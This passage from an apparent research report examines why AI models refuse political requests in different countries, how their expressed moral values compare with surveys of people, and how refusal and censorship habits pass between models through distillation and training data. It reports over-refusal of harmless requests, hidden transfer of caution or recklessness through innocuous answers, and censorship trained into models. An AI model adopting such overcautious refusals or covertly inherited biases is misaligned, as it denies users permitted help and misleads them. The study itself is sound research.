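The effect was strongest in Chinese, and the Board worked only in English, but English text contains state media too. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study of state media in web data, found that outlets under editorial control supplied 39% of the state-media pages in English web crawls in 2013 and 93% in 2025. These shares don't show how much of all English training text comes from governments.

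A bigger difficulty is that Waight and colleagues measured favourable answers, not refusals, and the two can differ widely. Llama 4 Maverick refused every flyer against Xi, yet whenever it gave an opinion on whether to support authorities in a restrictive jurisdiction, it answered no, usually citing human rights. If it had simply absorbed Beijing's view of itself, it should not have advised users against supporting the Communist Party.

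Post-training can also change how a model treats countries. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, had seven small open-weight models judge disputes between two countries, before and after post-training, and swapped the countries' roles. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from close to neutral on China to favouring it at odds of about 18 to 1, while the models from Meta, Google and Mistral all became less favourable to China. This test also measures preference, and seven models can at best suggest a link to the developer's country. But the results make sympathy for Beijing an even less likely reason for refusals by American models. Post-training could more plausibly have taught those models to avoid anything that looks risky.

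Several of the results are consistent with concern for the user's safety. In Liu and colleagues' requests, the user appears to live in the country concerned, and organising opposition in China could get that person arrested. American models refused such requests far more often than requests to organise support. In the Board's study, when models advised against protesting in restrictive jurisdictions, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive ones. These explanations may not give the real cause of the advice, but they show that the models associate restrictive jurisdictions with danger.

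Taiwan is an exception to this pattern. Criticising its government is legal and safe, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests for critical material about Taiwan and only 7.5% of those about the other permissive jurisdictions. For Claude Opus 4.1, the rates were 82.5% for Taiwan and 47.5% for the others. Perhaps these models treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject because so much of their training data about it concerns the dispute with China.

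Some evidence also points to legal caution. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned criminal penalties or lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting a monarch, in almost all of its reasoning about the Thai and Cambodian kings. For Chinese developers, domestic law is an obvious reason to restrict political content. Legal caution is a weaker explanation for Google or Meta when the user is in Australia. Neither legal caution nor safety explains why their models wrote every flyer against Erdoğan, since the Board chose Turkey because it enforces laws against such criticism.

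Neither experiment can distinguish between these explanations. Liu and colleagues controlled the wording of each request, but they could not assign models to countries at random or separate what a model learned from what a hosted service blocked. The small open-weight models also refused requests about China more often (36.8%) than requests about foreign democracies (22.2%), which suggests that service filters are not the only cause. The Board removed the optional filters but compared only ten jurisdictions, and its two groups differ in more than their speech laws. The five restrictive states are all undemocratic, and they also have less press freedom and more dangerous protests.

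Varying the user's location would help show why a model refuses a request. If Claude wrote a flyer against the Saudi crown prince for a rally in Brisbane but refused to write one for a rally in Riyadh, the likely reason would be safety or local law. If it refused both, the cause would more likely be its training text or a broad rule about the crown prince.

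## Surveys of the moral values models express

Researchers test whether models default to American public values by giving them questionnaires written for people and seeing which groups of people they answer like. Until recently, most of the models tested were American, so a lean towards American or Western answers revealed little about developers elsewhere.

### Twenty models answer two questionnaires

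*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to two surveys with those of thousands of Chinese and American people. It covers ten Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, and ten American models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0 has 36 statements, such as "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country". Respondents rate how well each one describes them from 1 to 5. The statements cover care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers also used 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia or terrorism are justifiable, answered on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They gave each model each survey 20 times and averaged the answers.

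Some people give high ratings to everything and others avoid the extremes. Haslett and colleagues wanted to compare priorities, so they rescaled each respondent's ratings by subtracting the respondent's average and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings vary. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each person's ratings and each model's. This is 1 when two sets of ratings follow the same pattern, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are exact opposites. For ratings rescaled this way, cosine similarity equals the ordinary correlation coefficient.

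Here is an invented example with three actions:

| Action | American respondent | Chinese respondent | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Casual sex | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Corporal punishment | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The American's ratings average 5, while the Chinese respondent's and the model's each average 3. After rescaling, the American's ratings and the model's both become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, so their similarity is 1. The Chinese respondent's ratings become 0, −1.22 and 1.22, which gives a similarity of −0.5 with the model. Before rescaling, however, the model's ratings of divorce and casual sex are closer to the Chinese respondent's. The measure compares the pattern of the ratings and does not reflect how permissive anyone is overall.

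On the moral foundations questionnaire, all 20 models were closer to American than to Chinese respondents. The same was true on the World Values Survey for the 15 models that answered every question. On that survey, the models' similarity to Chinese respondents was on average 0.30 lower than their similarity to Americans, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. On the moral foundations questionnaire, the model's country had no detectable effect. These results are more striking because the comparison with Chinese respondents used the models' answers in Chinese.

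Telling a model it was Chinese also changed little. On the World Values Survey, matching the model's assigned nationality to the respondents' raised the similarity between their answers by 0.038, and matching the language raised it by 0.042. Both effects were below 0.02 on the other questionnaire. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) describes an earlier audit in which assigning a nationality to later GPT models brought their answers closer to those of people in 71% to 81% of countries. A substantial gap remained in that audit, so the two results are compatible.

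A few subjects account for much of the models' lean towards American answers. When Haslett and colleagues left out the care statements, the gap on the moral foundations questionnaire shrank by about a third. Americans and models rated these statements higher than any others, while Chinese respondents gave them only average ratings. Leaving out the authority or loyalty statements widened the gap, so the models did not lean towards Americans on everything.

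The World Values Survey items that contributed most to the gap were homosexuality, corporal punishment, casual sex and claiming government benefits without being entitled to them. Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did, although Chinese respondents rated it as less justifiable than Americans did. The Chinese models' higher rating seems unlikely to reflect either Chinese opinion or a deliberate choice by Chinese developers.

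Haslett and colleagues suggest several causes, including the large share of English text online and training on American models' outputs. They attribute the care result to post-training, in which developers commonly teach models to be helpful, honest and harmless. A model trained to avoid harm will probably agree with statements about protecting people from harm. If so, the high care ratings come from shared industry practice, and their similarity to American respondents' answers may be a coincidence. The researchers could not test these explanations because the companies do not disclose their training data.

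### American, Western or liberal?

The comparison covers only two nationalities, so it cannot show whether the models' values are specifically American or reflect the broader lean towards English-speaking and Protestant European countries that Dhingra describes. The earlier audit found that lean in both older and newer GPT models.

*EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) asked 20 models to judge how acceptable the same 19 actions are in each of 55 countries. Their answers correlated with survey results at an average of 0.82 in Western regions and 0.61 elsewhere. The French model Mistral Large scored 0.81 across all countries, between two American models, GPT-4o (0.89) and Meta's Llama 3.3 (0.75). This tests how accurately models describe other people's norms, which may differ from the values the models express themselves. The models were most accurate for Western Europe and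 North America together, so the bias in their accuracy is better described as Western than American.

The lean may also be political. Haslett and colleagues describe the models' views on homosexuality and corporal punishment as liberal, and many Americans don't share those views. Earlier research cited in Barmettler's *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that post-training moved models' opinions towards those of liberal, higher-income people. The models' views might therefore be closer to those of a well-paid liberal in Shanghai than to those of a conservative in Alabama, but a comparison of national samples would not show this.

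On the moral foundations questionnaire, the average of the Chinese respondents' answers was slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people, so a model that reproduced average Chinese opinion perfectly would have appeared to lean American. Perhaps Chinese respondents disagreed more among themselves, which would lower their similarity to any fixed set of answers. This problem can't explain all of the models' lean, because all 20 models leaned substantially more American than the Chinese average did. The World Values Survey is still the better evidence, because on that survey the Chinese average was closer to Chinese individuals, as one would expect.

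### Judgements of political figures

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, appear to have reached the opposite conclusion. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, such as Edward Snowden. They chose this over a questionnaire because models' answers to direct questions can change with the wording. In a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked it to rate how positively the description portrayed the person on a five-point scale. They ran the test in late 2024, in up to six languages per model. The models included two from Mistral, as well as Jais from the United Arab Emirates and Silma from Saudi Arabia.

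The Western models were relatively favourable to figures linked with equality, minority groups and human rights. The two Arabic models rated such figures lower and differed most from the models of other regions. The Chinese models stood out mainly for their low ratings of China's critics.

Models from the same country differed too. Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to those who stressed national sovereignty. Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable than other Chinese models to advocates for disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's model favoured economic planners. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Alibaba was aiming at an international market and Baidu at a domestic one.

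The prompt's language accounts for part of the regional pattern. The researchers' best-known comparison is between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American group preferred Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese group preferred mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Because the developer's country and the language both changed, the comparison cannot show how much either one mattered. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) quotes one of the researchers, Tijl De Bie, as saying that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation".

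Language also mattered when Bladon and Bent had models judge disputes between two countries. Mistral's model went from odds of about 4 to 1 against France in English to about 1.6 to 1 in France's favour in French. The English figure is unreliable, because the model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 9%. Not every model favoured its developer's country. Post-training made Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI, slightly less favourable to China.

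### Where models agree and where they diverge

Models may agree on everyday morals and disagree on only part of politics, which would reconcile these results with Barmettler's. He gave 66 models from the United States, China, France, Canada and Israel a set of Swiss policy questions, such as whether to introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament.

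On Swiss political questions, all the models fell within a small centre-left area, and the developer's country did not predict their position within it (p = 0.872). Leading models agreed with one another more often than politicians from the same party did (92.3% compared with 88.6%). Chinese and French models therefore gave much the same answers to these questions as American ones.

The clearest national differences concern the developer's own state, its critics and its rivals. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 answered Haslett and colleagues' moral questions more like an American than a Chinese respondent, while a smaller version strongly favoured China in international disputes. A Chinese company has obvious reasons to train a model carefully on questions about the Chinese government, but much less reason to do so on divorce or Swiss wages.

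*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) reports that American and Chinese models differ in the same direction as people from the two countries on every cultural dimension tested. This is compatible with Haslett and colleagues' findings if Chinese models are a little closer to Chinese opinion than American models are, but still closer to American opinion than to Chinese opinion.

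The evidence on Arabic models is more mixed. In Buyl and colleagues' study they had a distinct outlook, as one would expect if local training text weakened an American or Western default. But *Which India Survives Translation?* describes a test in which 16 models, including some trained only on Arabic, preferred Western names and customs even when the setting was explicitly Arab. Arabic Wikipedia was the most Western-leaning of the Arabic text collections examined, so training on text in a local language does not guarantee local values.

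None of these value surveys included an Indian model. In *Inspect India Evals* (2026), India's Sarvam-M scored 60% on Indian cultural knowledge, compared with 10% to 30% for four foreign models. A model can answer questions about a country's customs correctly without expressing that country's moral views, so this result leaves open which moral values Indian models express.

### From a moral rating to a refusal

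A shared moral outlook does not guarantee a shared content policy. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 both answered the moral questionnaires more like Americans, yet later DeepSeek and Kimi models refused most of Liu and colleagues' requests for help with political activity in China. Their developers could leave an American-looking view of divorce unchanged and still train the models to avoid helping with protests in Guangzhou.

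The similarity measure is also poorly suited to predicting refusals, because it compares models' priorities, while a refusal depends on whether the model finds a particular request unacceptable. Two models could both rate casual sex as more justifiable than corporal punishment, yet one could write an explicit story that the other declined to write.

Researchers often have to discard the responses that would reveal the most about content policy. Five of the models Haslett and colleagues tested never answered some World Values Survey questions, such as whether abortion is justifiable, in any of the 20 attempts. Three were American (GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4) and two were Chinese (DeepSeek-V2 and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5), so caution about these subjects did not follow the developer's nationality. GPT-4o, Claude and ERNIE began answering once the prompt gave them a nationality.

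Barmettler excluded four models for refusing more than a quarter of the Swiss questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the most, at 83.6%. He also gave nine leading models the official voter information for 48 Swiss referendums and asked how they would vote. Gemini refused 98% of the time when it was given only a short German summary, but 13% when it was given the full text with the arguments for and against.

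The other eight models voted, but their votes did not match their questionnaire answers well. Most agreed more with left-wing parties on the questionnaire, but more with parties of the centre and centre-right on the referendums. Grok voted yes only three times and Mistral only eight, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. With eight models, Barmettler could easily have missed a moderate link between the two tests. But Grok and Mistral's tendency to vote against change would have been hard to predict from the questionnaire.

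A more general weakness of questionnaires is that a model may recognise a values test and answer it differently from how it would advise a user about a family conflict. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compares this to social desirability bias, people's tendency to give answers that make them look good. *GYROval* (2026) reports that models' absolute scores shift a lot with the framing of a question, and recommends checking whether the models' ranking stays the same. Haslett and colleagues' comparison between Chinese and American models is therefore probably more reliable than any single model's rating of divorce.

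For *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) put 864 survey questions to 26 models, including Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Qatar's Fanar and the Emirati Jais 2, and compared the answers with those of people in 16 Middle Eastern and North African countries. Twenty-nine of the questions covered subjects that Western safety training often targets, such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. Models that had completed post-training refused 23.9% of these questions and 12.4% of harmless ones, such as how important family is.

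Refusals and stated values often changed independently. Over three stages of post-training, OLMo's refusal rate on the sensitive questions rose from 9% to 36%, while its agreement with local opinion rose only from 0.60 to 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match. Across all the models, questions about Palestine had the highest refusal rate, but the answers models did give to them matched local opinion best.

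ALLaM refused sensitive questions 37.6 percentage points more often than harmless ones, the largest difference of any model tested. GPT-5 refused both at almost the same rate, and its answers to the sensitive questions were the most accurate. An American model was more willing than a Saudi one to say what people in the region think about homosexuality or religion. ALLaM's developers may have wanted caution on these subjects for local reasons, or they may have used imported safety data that taught the model to refuse.

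## How refusal habits pass from one model to another through training data

Imported safety data could teach a Gulf model to refuse because a model learns to imitate refusals in the same way as any other answer in its training data. Suppose a developer in Abu Dhabi collects examples for a new chatbot by sending thousands of prompts to an American model (the teacher) and saving the answers. Most are useful letters, summaries and worked equations. But one prompt asks for a satirical poem about a mayor, and the teacher's answer is an apology and a refusal to mock a real person. Unless the developer removes that answer, it goes into the training set with the others. The developer then trains the new model (the student) to predict each saved answer from its prompt, word by word.

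The student model easily learns the wording of a refusal. It also has to learn which requests to refuse, and that depends on the range of examples it is trained on. A single refusal to write a satirical poem about a real politician doesn't show whether the satire, the political subject or the use of a real person's name triggered it, so the student may refuse more requests than the teacher model did, or fewer.

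The wording of refusals in training data can change which requests a model refuses. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained models from several companies on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. In one version, each safety answer opened with a stock refusal and then gave a reason, and in another it gave only the reason. They then asked the models harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon. Meta's Llama helped with 40% of these after training with the stock refusals and 65% after training on reasons alone. For Mistral's model, the figures were 52% and 76%. The models trained on reasons alone complied with only 2% to 6% of harmful requests.

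Kim and Kim think the repeated apology teaches a model to react to surface words like "blow up". If so, a developer that copies another company's stock refusals into its training data may get a model that refuses requests about blowing up balloons, even though neither company has a rule about balloons.

### Four routes into a model

The simplest route is direct distillation, in which the developer queries the teacher model itself, as in the Abu Dhabi example. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that companies can also buy chatbot conversations from third parties, which is harder for the teacher's owner to stop. The buyer may not know which model wrote some of the answers.

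Public safety datasets can pass refusal habits between companies that have no contact with each other. Three well-known examples come from different places. Anthropic published a dataset of people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, based on helpfulness and harmlessness. PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, also compares pairs of answers but labels the two qualities separately. Do-Not-Answer, from researchers in Australia and the United Arab Emirates, collects questions that a responsible model should decline. A developer that trains on a shared dataset therefore does not necessarily adopt American limits on what a model should answer.

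A small amount of such data can matter. Kim and Kim took their 256 safety examples from a public dataset, and the same examples made a French and an American model overcautious in much the same way. But neither model had earlier chat training. A developer that mixes a public dataset with a million examples of its own might see little effect, so a dataset's name in a technical report shows little beyond the model's exposure to it.

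A developer can also fine-tune another company's base model, which means continuing its training instead of starting from scratch. India's Sarvam-M, for instance, was built on a French model, and Semafor reported that the American coding company Cursor drew criticism in March 2026 for building its Composer 2 model on Kimi 2.5, from China's Moonshot. The new model starts with the old one's refusals and opinions, which later training may or may not remove.

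A model can stop refusing questions and still keep its political opinions. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, tested a version of Alibaba's Qwen from which someone had removed the internal signal that produces refusals. It no longer refused any question about the 1989 Tiananmen killings, but it still affirmed in English and in both Chinese scripts that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. A company's product built on such a model could therefore pass tests for refusals and still repeat Beijing's position on Taiwan.

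The remaining route is web text. People post chatbot answers online, including apologetic refusals, and developers collect them as training data, so a model can learn to answer like ChatGPT even if nobody at the company chose to copy it. Amed and Knockel warn in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM* (2025) that models can pick up a government's positions from state-censored text in the same way.

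These routes can be very hard to tell apart afterwards. Ko also tested Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, an open-weight model from the American chip company NVIDIA. Asked in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, the model gave "yes" a probability of 91%. The probability was 6% when the same question was written in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan, and 3% in English. NVIDIA's documentation lists training data generated with Chinese companies' models, which suggests distillation. But Ko, who sits in Taiwan's parliament, also examined 740,000 Chinese web documents and found that Simplified text about Taiwan used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as Traditional text. Ordinary web text could also explain the result, and NVIDIA's documentation isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

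### What is known about distillation from American models

American accusations against Chinese developers became public in January 2025, when the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, said that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's model (Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*). In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude over 16 million prompts. In June it accused people affiliated with Alibaba of the largest such campaign it had found. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reports both of Anthropic's claims. It also includes a reply from a former research director at the Chinese company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique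 and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

The US government made similar accusations later that year. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials were finding watermarks from American models on many Chinese ones, according to Staunstrup's *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI* (2026). On 8 September, American agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distillation, and Anthropic has separately attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese labs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that none of these disclosures measures how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

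China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless the next day. It also defended distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). In July, Beijing had already accused American companies of training on Chinese examples (The Straits Times, *China accuses US AI firms of using its data*, 2026). NVIDIA's documentation supports that claim in at least one case.

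After its release in December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 sometimes told users that it was ChatGPT. This is decent evidence that its training data included ChatGPT's answers, which DeepSeek could have copied deliberately or collected from web pages. A watermark would likewise show that a model had learned from American output, but neither kind of evidence would show that the model had learned what to refuse.

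The 16 million prompts that Anthropic cited don't show that refusal habits pass between models through training data either. The companies it accused were allegedly trying to catch up with Claude's abilities, and a developer that wants better code has good reason to remove refusals from its training data. It can easily find most of the obvious ones by searching for phrases like "I can't help with that".

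The refusals of the accused companies' models don't follow a common pattern. In Weidener and colleagues' biology audit, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused most of the harmless requests, as did Claude Opus 4.7, which one might expect if Kimi had learned from Claude. But DeepSeek V3.2, whose maker faces the same accusation, refused none. The earlier Kimi K2.5 doesn't match Claude's refusals well either. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* quotes an April 2026 evaluation that found it about as capable as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in areas with dangerous uses, but significantly less likely to refuse requests about chemical, biological and similar weapons. Moonshot could have copied much of Claude's ability without its refusal habits.

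In 2023, ByteDance's founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rival models, and Anthropic had not accused the company of distillation when Stan (2026) wrote about the ban in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. Yet ByteDance's Doubao refused most of Liu and colleagues' requests about foreign democracies, while the American models refused none of them. If the ban held, Doubao's refusals did not come from distilling an American model.

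### Experiments with a known teacher

Researchers can avoid much of this guesswork by training a student model themselves or by testing one whose teacher model is public. Most of the recent experiments used Chinese models as teachers.

| Experiment | What the student learned from | Student | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own distilled models | About 800,000 examples, used to distil DeepSeek-R1 | Six Qwen and Llama models | Censored 0.15% to 0.30% of 10,030 prompts that R1 censors |
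| Added Taiwan answers | 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan | Qwen2.5-7B | Censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan |
| CTGT's finance model | DeepSeek V4 Flash's help with finance problems | OpenAI's GPT-OSS | Treated Chinese topics almost exactly as before |
| Imprinting | Correct answers to science and reasoning questions | Models from Alibaba, Mistral and IBM | Took on the teacher's attitude to harm, with no consistent change in refusals |

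In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) ran the two experiments at the top of the table. They first collected 10,030 English questions that DeepSeek-R1 would not answer properly but that three American models did not treat as unsafe. R1 openly refused only 2.7% of them and gave a stock statement favourable to China in response to the rest, so most of what they call censorship is deflection.

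DeepSeek had trained six smaller models to reason like R1. They did well on mathematics and code, but they also answered nearly all of the questions that R1 had avoided. The few they didn't answer were mostly about Tiananmen, and Naseh and colleagues think some censored answers may have accidentally ended up in DeepSeek's training set.

The researchers then deliberately added a few of R1's stock answers about Taiwan to a reasoning dataset and trained a small Qwen model on it. With ten such answers, the model censored 82% of new questions about Taiwan, and with thirty it censored 95.5%. When they replaced each of the ten stock answers with the same refusal sentence, the rate was 98.5%, probably because a single repeated sentence is easier to learn. The model's scores on mathematics and science tests barely changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed the censorship.

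The student also became more likely to censor questions about other subjects sensitive in China, although all the added examples concerned Taiwan. Training on thirty refusals from an American model about one kind of nude picture might similarly make a student more likely to refuse requests about other pictures, but the experiment did not test refusals from an American teacher. Qwen is also a Chinese model, and a model from elsewhere might have needed more examples.

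In a July 2026 study, the San Francisco company CTGT tested whether a student model would pick up a Chinese model's censorship from answers that had nothing to do with China. It found that the student did not, although several news reports have cited the study as evidence that censorship passes between models. Asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, DeepSeek's model claimed there was no evidence that they existed. The student it had helped to train said the evidence showed that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities", Semafor reports.

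CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a Chinese subject with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four AI judges from American companies scored the answers from 0 to 100. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, a summary by CTGT's founder posted by cgorlla, reports that the teacher's scores for Chinese and other subjects differed by 45 points on the main political pairs, while every student stayed within one point of its original American model.

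The result is reassuring for a bank that wants a cheap finance model, but it is narrow. The training data contained nothing about China, and according to a passage from the write-up quoted in the same online discussion, there were only 220 training prompts. CTGT tried one teacher, with students built on one family of models, and did not test ordinary safety refusals, such as those about weapons. It also sells distilled models to companies, although it says these do not use Chinese models. The study is good evidence that a student doesn't automatically absorb everything about its teacher, but it doesn't contradict Naseh and colleagues, whose student was trained on the censored answers themselves.

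### Habits that pass through harmless answers

CTGT had reason to expect some inheritance. Research published by Anthropic in 2025 showed that a model made to prefer owls could pass that preference to another model through lists of numbers that never mentioned owls. The researchers call this subliminal learning. In their experiments, it worked only when the model that generated the numbers and the model trained on them shared the same base model. The traits they tested, such as favourite animals, were simple, according to Nature Asia. DeepSeek and GPT-OSS have different base models, so CTGT's result is what this research would predict.

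Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, found an effect that does cross between model families. They made two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, one more willing and one less willing to put people at risk to finish a task. Both versions then answered the same questions, drawn from a pool of 16,364 in science and related subjects, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. None of the data included a harmful request or a refusal.

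Student models trained on these answers picked up their teacher's caution or recklessness. In tests where a model had to choose between its goal and human safety, IBM's Granite avoided harm 52% of the time after learning from the careful teacher and 28% after learning from the reckless one. For a small Qwen student, the figures were 59% and 31%. The effect was weaker and less consistent when Tang and Yen used a Mistral model as the teacher.

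The signal was hard to see in the text. At about 2% of positions, the two teachers would have chosen different next words, often ordinary ones such as "how" or "hold". When Tang and Yen left those positions out of training, the gap between the students shrank by 59% for Granite and 29% for Qwen. The effect also persisted when another model rewrote the answers. A developer that deletes every apology from a teacher's answers may therefore still pass some of the teacher's caution on to its own model.

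For refusals, however, Tang and Yen found no consistent difference between students of the careful and the reckless teacher on two standard tests of harmful requests. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the teachers themselves hardly differed on those tests. On one, they complied with 5.0% and 5.5% of the requests, so there was little difference for the students to inherit. A better experiment would use two teachers that refuse different things and still keep every refusal out of the students' training data.

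Training after distillation reduces these effects but does not always remove them. Tang and Yen gave their student models further safety training based on preferences between answers, and all the models became more careful. But those that had learned from the reckless teacher still avoided harm less often than those taught by the unmodified model. Most commercial developers do a lot of post-training, so users would see an inherited habit only if it persisted through that training too. This is also a reason for caution about Haslett and colleagues' suggestion that Chinese models partly learned their moral answers from American outputs.

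### What would prove an American origin

Shared refusal wording is weak evidence that one model was trained on another's output, since the same apologies appear all over the web. Refusing and answering the same requests is better evidence, but only if other models treat those requests differently.

Naseh and colleagues found that an existing set of 1,156 prompts about subjects sensitive in China did not meet this condition. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of them, mostly because the prompts were harmful regardless of the country they concerned. Comparing DeepSeek and OpenAI on that set might have suggested that the two companies had similar limits on Chinese politics. The difference between them was clear on the 10,030 questions that the researchers chose more carefully.

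The pattern of a model's refusals can also help to identify where it learned them. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that Chinese models refused questions about Tiananmen however they were phrased, whereas Microsoft's Phi-4 refused more as the wording became more extreme. A model trained on Phi-4's outputs should also refuse more as the wording becomes more extreme. If it refuses a whole topic regardless of wording, it probably learned that from another source.

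Researchers can also compare models' internal features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a feature connected with support for the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. But the two companies are subject to the same law and train on much of the same Chinese text, so their models could have developed similar features independently. Similar features in a French and an American model could also have developed independently.

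The strongest test would use a known teacher model with an unusual refusal habit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, mostly refused to write the Oversight Board's flyers against Turkey's President Erdoğan, while Llama 4 Maverick wrote them all. A researcher could take a French or Indian model that writes such flyers and train one copy on Claude's answers and another on Llama's. If only the copy trained on Claude's answers began to refuse, the refusals would have come from Claude. Training a third copy on Claude's answers with the refusals removed would show whether the habit can pass without examples of refusal.

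Outside experiments, developers usually keep the teacher model secret. Identifying it from the finished model alone is very difficult, but comparing that model with an earlier version makes it easier. Open-weight developers such as Alibaba and Mistral often release several generations, so outsiders could check whether a new version had moved closer to a particular American model in what it refuses. A match would still only suggest the influence of one company. If an Indian model had inherited a reluctance to write Erdoğan flyers from Claude, for example, it would be hard to call that reluctance an American norm.

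None of the experiments in the table tested whether an American model's refusals pass to a student model developed in another country. Even if Anthropic is right about all 16 million prompts, that would not show whether DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models learned what to refuse from Claude.

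## China: legal duties and the refusals of DeepSeek and Qwen

DeepSeek and Alibaba have legal reasons, unrelated to Claude or ChatGPT, to restrict what their models say about Chinese politics. Chinese law treats a company that offers a chatbot to the public as the producer of whatever the chatbot generates, and the list of banned content starts with politics.

The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. An English version is available from AGORA, an archive of AI laws. Article 4 requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values". It bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, as well as terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and false information. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the fault by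 measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities. Filtering the model's answers alone might not satisfy this duty.

The Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and universities that develop a model without offering it to the mainland public, so they place no duties on a firm in Lyon that downloads Qwen for its French customers. They also cover foreign services that reach mainland users, and the regulator can have other agencies take technical measures against those that break the rules.

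Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The April 2023 draft would have required an assessment before any public launch (Library of Congress, 2023). Under the final rules, a general chatbot that discusses the news would probably still need an assessment.

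### Question banks and pass marks

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, specifies how often a model must refuse, which the Measures do not. It has been in effect since November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of socialist core values, such as subversion, separatism and pornography, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The others concern business misconduct, other people's rights, and accuracy in sensitive fields such as medicine. Assessors check the training data and the model against numerical limits.

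| What assessors check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Random sample before and after collection | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training data | 4,000 items by hand, 10% of the data by software | 96% acceptable by hand, 98% by software |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
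| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

A model is asked 300 questions from each of the last two banks and must refuse at least 285 from the first of these and no more than 15 from the second. The second has to include questions about China's system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model that refuses everything about China cannot pass. But in the test of the model's answers, an answer that harms the national image counts as a failure. The easiest way to pass both tests is to give the official account. This may be why Naseh and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 gave stock statements favourable to China far more often than it openly refused.

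The test of answers also applies to the model's output before any further processing. A developer therefore can't pass by using a service filter to delete bad answers. The restriction has to be built into the model itself, so downloaded copies will contain it too.

The standard also calls for filters that detect illegal prompts and for suspending users who repeatedly enter them. It recommends that assessments use a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly.

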